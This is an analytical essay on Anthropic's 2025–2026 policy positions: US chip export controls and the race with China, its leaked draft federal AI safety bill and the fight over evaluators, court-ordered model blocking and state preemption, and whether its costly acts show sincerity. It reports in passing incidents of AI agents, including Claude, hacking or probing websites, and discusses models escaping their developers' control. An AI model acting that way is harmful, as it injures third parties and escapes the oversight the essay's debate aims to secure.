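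Export controls may help safety laws politically. Opponents of regulation often say that it would let China win. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei answered that the real danger to American leadership was filling Chinese data centres with American chips, not a state law that covered only the largest companies. A legislator who accepts this can vote for a safety bill without feeling soft on China. The drawback is that legislators also learn to judge AI policy by whether it helps America stay ahead of China.

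Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a big lead is safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding teams increases the danger under some conditions and reduces it under others. That result is about the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it supports his doubt only indirectly. Still, Anthropic's argument requires evidence that developers with longer leads have been more careful, which Anthropic did not give.

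### Would China race harder?

Critics have a serious worry that export controls could push China into a race. The United States says that AI will decide the military balance, then tries to stop China from getting it. That would give Chinese leaders good reason to spend more on their own chips, move faster, and suspect that any American proposal for a joint slowdown was a trick to stay ahead. The controls are meant to gain time, but they could then leave less of it. One participant on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, arguing that export controls were enough to start an arms race by themselves, and that AI policy people who backed them must find such a race acceptable.

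China's official response fits this worry. Stan reported that its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". In the state-run Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted to contain China while also seeking its cooperation. Beijing would oppose the controls whatever it thought about safety, so its anger is weak evidence. But the contradiction Xiang described is real, and people with no stake in Beijing's position have noticed it too. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage Amodei wanted.

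Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is one of a few Chinese developers who have described their motives. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wrote that he felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one person's account, and he was thinking mainly of competition between companies, which would exist without export controls. Still, distrust like his would make it harder for Anthropic to persuade Chinese developers to slow down.

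Anthropic replies that China was already racing, since Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls began. The controls therefore can't have caused those programmes, though they could still have made them larger or more urgent. Ding adds that the downside of the controls depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens within two years, Chinese chip factories that take ten years to build hardly matter. If it takes a decade or more, the controls may push China to build an independent chip industry that the United States can no longer influence.

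He expects the slower timetable because electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change armies and economies. He also mocked Anthropic for always predicting that transformative AI is two years away. That joke has aged badly, because AI progress has sped up a good deal since he wrote it in May 2026. His point about adoption could still hold, since an army has to reorganise around a new technology.

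### Do controls help or hurt an agreement?

Many people in the safety community think the world will eventually need an agreement with China on AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has already held back an international safety framework. Ding thinks tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder, especially if an agreement had to rely on checks built into the chips, which inspectors could use to confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model. If China relied entirely on its own chips, the United States would have less influence over whether they contained these checks, or whether anyone could trust them. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, and asks only that Anthropic admit this drawback.

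Anthropic claims the opposite, that talks have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead, because a large lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing. This argument has some merit. A government that thinks it is about to win has little reason to accept limits, so a China that expected to overtake the United States might refuse to sign an agreement.

Export controls give the most bargaining power to a government that is willing to relax them. Washington could offer China some chips in return for inspections and a limit on training runs. Amodei's plan is to negotiate while keeping the controls in place, which rules out that offer. China's only reason to agree would then be fear of losing, and a government that fears losing might also decide that a treaty would make its inferiority permanent.

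In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had set up with China in September. The hotline shows that some cooperation is possible while chip controls are in force. But it is a weak test of his policy, because Washington had loosened the controls earlier that year and a hotline requires far less of China than a slowdown would.

Forum participants have discussed whether negotiation with China should come before export controls. One argued for trying to negotiate an international framework first and keeping export controls as the fallback, since a failed attempt to force China out of the race could be disastrous. Another asked what Anthropic would do if the United States pulled ahead and then found that it could not safely go further, when coordinating with China might be harder than it is now. This is a good question for Anthropic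 because its plan depends on China cooperating after years of American efforts to keep China behind.

### Does Anthropic gain from weaker competitors?

Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in response to the September essay. Anthropic's May paper shows how much American companies could gain. In its hopeful scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies, while in its bad one, cheap Chinese models win a large and growing share of the world market. An American AI company would prefer the first scenario even if it had no interest in safety.

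Some of the requests also place little burden on Anthropic. Clark's proposal to restrict exports of certain model weights would affect companies that publish their weights more than Anthropic, which keeps its own private. Shultz makes a similar complaint about distillation, which he calls a commercial concern rather than a national security threat. It can be both, since a copied model takes business from the company that trained the original and may also lack the original's safeguards.

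Some evidence suggests that commercial self-interest does not fully explain Anthropic's support for the controls. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, protection from Chinese competitors was worth little to Anthropic at the time, although it could be worth more later if Chinese models stay cheap and improve. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers. Government limits on foreign access have affected its own products too. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reported that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

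Like Anthropic, OpenAI would benefit if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but it has stopped supporting export controls, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors therefore cannot fully explain Anthropic's position. Anthropic may also be acting out of conviction, or the two companies may have judged their relations with the White House differently.

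### Did safety writers examine the argument?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed a list of costly acts that Amodei gave in Anthropic's defence in October 2026, including its support for export controls and its ban on Chinese-owned customers. Mowshowitz agreed that "these came at substantial cost to Anthropic". In that post he credited the company for accepting the cost and did not discuss whether the controls make anyone safer. Earlier in the year, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he had reviewed Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which also argued against selling chips to China, and called the essay "a mild positive update on Anthropic".

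People who approved of Anthropic's position were not necessarily giving the company credit by default. Mowshowitz had argued against chip sales to China in his own posts, so he had reasons to agree with Anthropic that did not depend on trusting it. Aschenbrenner made the argument about lead time before Anthropic did. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded from the economics of the industry that policies on making chips would not affect AI progress much but that export controls probably would. Somebody who had reached that view independently could reasonably approve when a large AI company agreed.

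LessWrong readers discussing *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post that shared Amodei's DeepSeek essay, asked why Nvidia's projected revenue was so much larger than his figure for the cost of training Claude, and whether he was playing down one of DeepSeek's models. These are reasonable questions, but answering them would not show whether a longer American lead would make AI safer.

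Other writers did examine the premises. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* warned the safety community that some ways of discussing the subject hide some truths and encourage a "conflict-oriented mindset". It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023, more than a year before Amodei's DeepSeek essay. In February 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, asked Amodei whether a race was inevitable and how he reconciled export controls with his belief that AI would benefit humanity broadly. The forum participants who asked about arms races and the order of negotiations were also testing the argument itself.

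Ding examined Anthropic's assumptions more thoroughly than any of them, and he was disappointed that the May paper had caused so little debate. He suggested that many of the people best placed to criticise it now worked for Anthropic or hoped to. He named no one who had kept quiet for that reason, and some who said nothing may have agreed with the paper. But Anthropic has hired several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, so there are fewer independent experts to check its claims about China.

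## Why did safety advocates object to Anthropic's draft federal bill?

Safety writers read Anthropic's draft federal bill much more closely than its case for export controls, which few of them had tested. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Within four days Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of it, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, said the company was on the defensive. Critics, who also had a stronger bill to compare it with, objected that the draft would cancel state safety laws and in exchange give the federal government a power to stop dangerous models, but one it could hardly ever use.

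### The framework, the House bill and the June order

The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published on 10 June 2026. Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules covered four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI systems that automate research in ways that worsen the other three.

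Each developer would publish a report every six months on the risks that remained despite its safeguards. It would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident, including any theft of a model's weights. SB 53 requires developers to report such a theft only after somebody is hurt. An independent evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review of the developer's risk report.

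Anthropic offered lawmakers several options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, with temporary orders available in emergencies. When Anthropic announced the framework, it asked for a blocking power that went beyond both current law and the existing proposals in Congress.

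One of those proposals was the Great American AI Act, a six-day-old discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan. Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* listed independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections among the draft's terms. The audits built on those in Illinois's SB 315 and went much further, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* said the draft also covered workforce training and international standards, but considered the frontier rules the most important part for many developers.

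Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. Some in the safety community still thought it inadequate. Roll Call had reported in June that a safety group found the discussion draft too weak against the "dangers of advanced AI".

Meanwhile, the federal government had improvised a block on two Anthropic models. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Politico wrote that officials and executives had settled the matter in "a whirlwind series of phone calls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic responded that the government should block a model only after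 a fair and transparent evaluation.

### The terms of the draft

Much of the draft resembles the state laws it would replace. Frontier developers would write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The draft adds independent evaluators and the power to block a model.

Evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal "department, agency, or officer" could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

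The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The comparison below tests that claim. Its description of the draft is based on Bot Mutiny's summary of the Politico report and on *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a critical article in Transformer.

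| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who meet government standards, possibly with a licence | Anyone who registers and certifies themselves |
| Who pays them | Preferably government or a pooled industry fund | The developer may pay |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe, missing reports or an inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
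| Who orders the block | An agency or a court, depending on the option lawmakers choose | A federal court, after Commerce petitions it |
| Updating the rules | Yearly agency review, with some power to make rules | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| State laws | Displaced only on functions Congress expressly takes over, and only by a law as strong as the framework | Displaced on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and on suspending models over catastrophic risk |

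The spokesperson's claim is true of the draft's outline but not of much of its detail. Anthropic had listed court enforcement as an option in June, so including it in the draft is not by itself a departure from the framework. But on nearly every row, the draft takes the framework's lightest option or something lighter.

### An evaluator finds a dangerous model

In the SB 53 example, the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Suppose this time that an outside evaluator discovers this ability two weeks before release and finishes its assessment on a Monday morning.

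Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has to decide whether the danger is imminent. If it thinks so, it must tell Commerce by Thursday morning. Commerce then has to build a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings and take it to court. The developer can argue that the danger isn't imminent, because nobody is known to be planning an attack and an attacker would still have to get past the model's filter and obtain the materials. The judge decides without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal official can block the model in the meantime.

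Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have had to meet federal requirements to do the work. The government could then stop the release, and Hashim judges this would be far easier than under Anthropic's draft. States would lose many of their frontier AI rules, but the bill does not specifically prevent a state court from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

Under existing law, there might be no evaluator. Illinois requires an annual audit, but the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own rules. If the company hired an evaluator and ignored the finding, California could sue only if the release broke the company's published framework. Commerce could try another export-control order, like the one in June. A state attorney general could also ask a state court for an injunction under general laws against dangerous conduct, but a judge probably wouldn't grant one before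 anyone was hurt.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry" and that it probably makes a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is today. He is right about state courts, which the draft would bar from blocking a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. But the draft would also create a new federal petition. Whether a dangerous model would be harder to stop overall depends on how likely a state court is to act, compared with a federal judge applying a strict test. Nobody has good evidence on either, so Hashim's claim that the draft "arguably" makes blocking harder is about as strong as the text supports.

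### Who would check the evaluators?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected to the lack of licensing for evaluators. He wrote that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". For example, one evaluator might want three months and a copy of the model without its safeguards, while another might offer to review the company's own test results in two weeks for a fifth of the price. Both could register, and a developer trying to release before a rival would have a strong reason to hire the second.

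The rule against paying for results does not solve this, because evaluators would still want repeat business, as in Massachusetts. The rest of the draft depends on the evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator misses the danger or calls it remote, Commerce gets no 72-hour report and has little evidence to take to a judge.

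Anthropic itself had described this problem in the framework as "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Under the framework, evaluators would also certify their own independence, but as a condition of getting a licence or qualifying in some other way. The draft kept this certification but did not require a licence.

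The draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators. There are reasons to phase standards in rather than require licences from the start. Few organisations can do this work today, as Anthropic admitted in June, so a strict scheme might leave developers with nobody to hire. An administration could also use licensing to keep out evaluators it disliked.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X that weekend. In his reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he mentioned evaluators only when discussing preemption, writing that Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for them. That would help if a large state set such standards, but it would also leave the quality of a federal safety check to state legislatures, an odd result for a company that prefers one national rule.

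### Should a court decide before the model comes down?

Cimino said that Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with workplace and chemical hazards. He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted a meaningful standard to prevent its abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He did not say whether the draft's bar was too high.

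Calvin thought it was lopsided because the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. This criticism is fair, although a judge who finds an imminent risk of mass casualties has already considered the danger to the public. American courts weigh the hardship to both sides when they consider an ordinary injunction, so if a law lists only one side, the developer's lawyers can argue that Congress meant that side to count for more. The developer can also document its lost revenue precisely, while Commerce has to estimate the chance of an attack that has not happened.

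The words "without deference" add to the difficulty by removing the weight courts usually give to an agency's technical judgment. A judge with no background in biology might have to choose between the government's scientists and the developer's, and the developer's would know the model better.

Mowshowitz rejected Cimino's comparison with workplace safety. He argued that workplace dangers are ordinary ones, where it makes sense to weigh costs against benefits, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent. He added that even workplace law allows fast action, because the government can get a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to follow the same sequence with AI, taking the model down first and arguing about it in court afterward. In his view, the government already does this without a proper procedure, as it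 did with Fable 5.

Amodei defended court review in his December post on X. The June order is a good argument for some outside check, because a government that can switch off a company's main product by telephone can also use that threat to get something unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously too, though he thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests first.

The remaining dispute is about who bears the risk of delay. If the government blocks a safe model and a judge reverses the order two weeks later, the developer loses two weeks of sales and perhaps some customers for good. But if the government has to wait two weeks for permission to block a dangerous model, anybody with an account may be able to use it in the meantime. That can be much worse, which favours letting the government act first, provided that the order lapses unless a court confirms it. Anthropic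 had included this design among its June options. It would have met much of Mowshowitz's objection while still letting the developer contest the order in court.

### Fifty people, or a billion dollars

Safety advocates also thought the threshold for blocking a model was too high. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law, that it did not limit a company's liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider it anyway.

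The draft's numbers come from SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and write about. The draft would instead use them to decide when the government may step in, and it would require the risk to be imminent, while SB 53 requires it only to be material. A threshold that is reasonable for a reporting duty can be far too high for an emergency power.

In the summer of 2026, leading AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents had hacked or probed websites. None appears to have caused mass deaths or $1 billion of damage. TechCrunch remarked that the draft's risks were rather far from those worrying the industry, as Bot Mutiny reported. The remark is a little unfair, because the draft does cover cyberattacks and models that escape control, and an agent that breaks into one website may be a warning of something larger. But a judge could easily find that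 such a break-in isn't an imminent catastrophe.

Mowshowitz thought incidents like these meant advocates could reasonably demand more. He saw the old thresholds as a compromise with an industry that could frighten legislators with stories about trivial harms. By October advocates could point to real cases, and he thought the balance of power had shifted. In his view, Anthropic had copied the terms of an earlier compromise just when its own side could have asked for better ones.

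### What the states would lose

The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. Stanciuc says laws on child safety and civil rights would survive, and Cimino says whistleblower laws and liability under state common law (law made through court decisions) would too. As under the framework, victims could still sue after an attack, but a state could not require better evaluations beforehand.

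The FRONTIER Act would displace mostly the same state laws as Anthropic's draft, so critics could not fault Anthropic for preemption alone. They objected that the draft would also ban states from suspending a model, and that the federal government would offer so little in return. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, wrote that a law cancelling many state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

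Under the draft, only Congress could require new tests, and Amodei himself has complained about how slowly it moves. If evaluators discovered in 2027 that models had become dangerous in a way that existing tests do not measure, neither Commerce nor the states could require a new one. Hashim called this rigidity indefensible given Anthropic's own forecasts, since Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to build its own successors within a year. It also contradicts what Anthropic wrote when it endorsed SB 53, that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops.

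Cimino defended narrow preemption as a normal feature of American law, citing the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices. These examples help his critics, because in both fields states give way to an agency that can refuse permission in advance. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence before it can operate, and a high-risk device generally needs federal approval before anyone can sell it. The agency in Anthropic's draft would have to persuade a judge instead.

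He also wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard. That isn't quite accurate, because when Amodei opposed the moratorium in June 2025, he offered to let a federal transparency standard, which is not a very strong one, supersede state laws.

In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to preempt state law without a federal regime that matched the framework's strongest measures. By that test, the company should have opposed its own draft bill, which had no standards for evaluators and a narrower blocking power than the framework described. The draft would probably also have cancelled the outside evaluations in Massachusetts that Anthropic was supporting around the same time. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's head of state relations had told Politico he hoped states would keep passing ever-stronger safety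 laws.

### Why Anthropic wrote it this way

Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. He quoted an earlier post in which Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

The theory fits the draft's timing and the clause that bars other agencies from suspending a model. But Anthropic's caution about regulators is older than the June order, as its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 showed. The draft also gives the leading role to Commerce, the department that issued the order, which would be a strange choice if the main purpose were to avoid a repeat. And Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could send the same order again, though the ban on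 other suspensions seems broad enough that it might prevent this. A revised text should settle the question, because companies and officials would otherwise be arguing about it during an emergency.

Cimino gave a more ordinary explanation. Congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic wrote one and sent it to a few of them. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on slowing down, were too new to put into legal language. That explains why the draft didn't limit the pace of AI development, but not why it omitted evaluator licensing, which was already in the framework.

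Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic circulating a draft bill at all. He argued that a company that does this is telling legislators what it is asking for, and that negotiations tend to produce something weaker than the request. An office that wanted a weaker law than the FRONTIER Act could now say that the most safety-minded developer had proposed one.

The worry was practical because Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, had been negotiating their own bill for months. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that people involved considered the Senate bill the only viable option before 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted a larger government role in reviewing models. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet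 Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If that is accurate, the company had real influence over the outcome. However, the sources are anonymous, and the report does not establish whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

Hashim, one of the harshest reviewers, thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies, on what happens when a model escapes containment, and on the risks of automating AI research. But he counted these provisions as one step forward against "two massive steps back". The security rules matter because a court order would not stop someone who had stolen a model. A good compromise would add all three sets of provisions to the FRONTIER Act.

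### What changed after the leak

Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Besides the states' role in evaluator standards, he wanted to clarify that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that places no limits on state or federal regulation, and that Anthropic had to address the full range of concerns about preemption. Mowshowitz thought this answer was better than a full defence of the text but still unacceptable, because Cimino treated the draft's problems as details to adjust.

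Amodei went further in his December post, writing that the preemption text had been too broad and that he had not read it. That makes it less likely that the clause reflected his considered decision, but sending Congress text he had not read was a serious lapse for the company. He had, by his own account, done much of the drafting on SB 1047 himself. In 2026 Anthropic was far more influential and the bill was federal, yet he did not check the language its staff provided on the most disputed question in AI law. Any office that adopted the language would have had no way of knowing he had not checked it.

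By then he had published a different set of proposals. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined five elements that he thought federal, state and foreign AI laws should include. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, explains how they would work:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can be stolen or go wrong before anyone releases it.
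- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or evaluators they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do, and check that its safety practices work as described.
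- **A speed limit.** The law would restrict how quickly companies could use each new model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun its own trial with a 14-day wait.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without safety and security to match. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power used for research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

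These proposals address several objections to the draft. They would restore licensing, and the government would no longer need to show that a catastrophe is imminent. In the example, the agency could halt the release because the model can help make a biological weapon and the safeguards are too weak. It could even have stopped the training run. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, which is much nearer to what Mowshowitz and Calvin wanted than to what Anthropic had sent Congress.

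Amodei also wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that a company's compliance should not shield it from liability. "Mainly" and "most" allow for exceptions, and if outside evaluation were one, states would lose the same power they would have lost under the draft.

Amodei's outline also leaves the role of the courts unsettled. In the essay he asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret, and in December he defended court review. Both positions are compatible with a law under which an agency decides first and a court reviews the decision afterwards, as Mowshowitz proposed. They are also compatible with a law under which the agency must win in court before it can act, as in the draft. The choice between these determines how fast the government could stop a model.

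No revised bill appears to have become public by early December 2026. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, though it would still need the president's signature. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

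## Did these positions cost Anthropic anything, and does cost prove sincerity?

Three days after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, the argument shifted from the bill to the company itself. On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's answer to its critics still missed the heart of the issue, and he listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company it was. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei's post had more than 800,000 views within hours.

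### What a costly act tells an observer

Amodei was appealing to what economists call a costly signal. Any company can say it cares about safety, so saying it is weak evidence that it does. A company that cares only about profit is much less likely to give up customers or anger the White House, so a company that does either probably wants something besides profit.

Suppose there are 200 AI companies, and half of them care about safety for its own sake while the other half care only about profit. A legislature proposes a law that would require what they all do already. Perhaps 90 of the companies that care about safety endorse it, and so do 75 of the others, which want the good press. An observer who sees one company endorse the law should put the chance that it cares about safety at 90 out of 165, or about 55 per cent, which is only slightly higher than the 50 per cent they started with.

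Now suppose a company can support a safety measure only by turning away a large group of customers. If 40 of the caring companies and only 5 of the profit-seekers do so, the chance that a company turning customers away is a caring one is 40 out of 45, or 89 per cent.

The result depends on how common the observer thought sincerity was to begin with. Somebody who thinks that only one company in ten cares should put the chance that this one does at about 47 per cent after seeing the same sacrifice. The result also depends on hidden benefits. If turning customers away impresses recruits, perhaps 20 of the profit-seekers would do it, and the 89 per cent falls to 67. So the size of the loss matters less than how unlikely a profit-seeking company would have been to make the same decision, given what it expected to lose and gain.

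### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Mowshowitz published Calvin's nine complaints with a summary of Amodei's replies.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; $500 billion of deals for computing power; Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
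| A new version of Anthropic's own safety policy, which drops its promise to slow or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| A second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| A letter telling Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers came from a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back | Could have been handled better |
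| The comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after White House accords on AI | Could have been handled better |
| The draft federal bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three, but seemed to think that a company making many decisions will always get some wrong.

The two complaints he defended matter for policy because SB 53 makes a developer follow whatever framework it publishes. If Anthropic uses its "frontier compliance framework" for this purpose, as the name suggests, and that document has no binding rules on internal use, then California has nothing to enforce there. Anthropic can support the law, and suffer politically for it, while also deciding how much the law requires of the company.

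The letter to Congress is probably the one that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained about in September. Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions about the incidents. Releasing the logs would have been a good costly signal because it might have been embarrassing.

Three of the nine decisions on Amodei's list were policy positions: Anthropic's part in SB 53 and other state laws, its support for export controls, and Amodei's June essay calling for binding rules. The other six were Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, a dispute with the Defense Department, strict safeguards on biology, a four-month delay in releasing its Mythos models widely, detailed safety reports, and a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei said the list covered the past year,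 but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and banned Chinese-owned customers slightly earlier, in September 2025.

Amodei argued that his list far outweighed Calvin's, but it is hard to see how anyone could weigh one against the other. The nine decisions are also weaker evidence than they look, because they aren't independent. If Anthropic made all of them partly to keep its safety-minded staff, that one motive explains the whole list. Calvin was also mostly asking whether Anthropic's conduct was good enough, while Amodei answered with evidence that the company meant well.

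Amodei called the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that it is possible to build AI responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. He added that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier. CA23 (2026) accepts part of this in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, listing the policy influence that comes with commercial success among the arguments in Anthropic's favour. But the strategy also makes Anthropic's motives harder to judge, because if staying at the frontier serves safety, then so does almost anything that makes money.

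Mowshowitz welcomed Amodei's long reply and accepted that the decisions had cost Anthropic a lot. Amodei had pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz did not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence of sincerity than free choices would be. He concluded that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The sacrifices also did not change his view that the draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how many state laws it would have displaced.

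### What Anthropic paid for its policy positions

The best-documented cost is hostility from the Trump administration. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay Jack Clark had shared about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The Decoder, a technology news site, traced the criticism mainly to Anthropic's support for SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks before.

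In the December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei wrote that parts of the government had treated Anthropic with hostility partly because of its work on state laws. Sacks gave the same reason, so the claim doesn't rest on Amodei's word alone. Anthropic could also have expected the hostility, since White House officials were already complaining in May 2025 about its lobbying against the moratorium. It endorsed SB 53 that September anyway, which makes the endorsement more revealing than if the attack had been a surprise.

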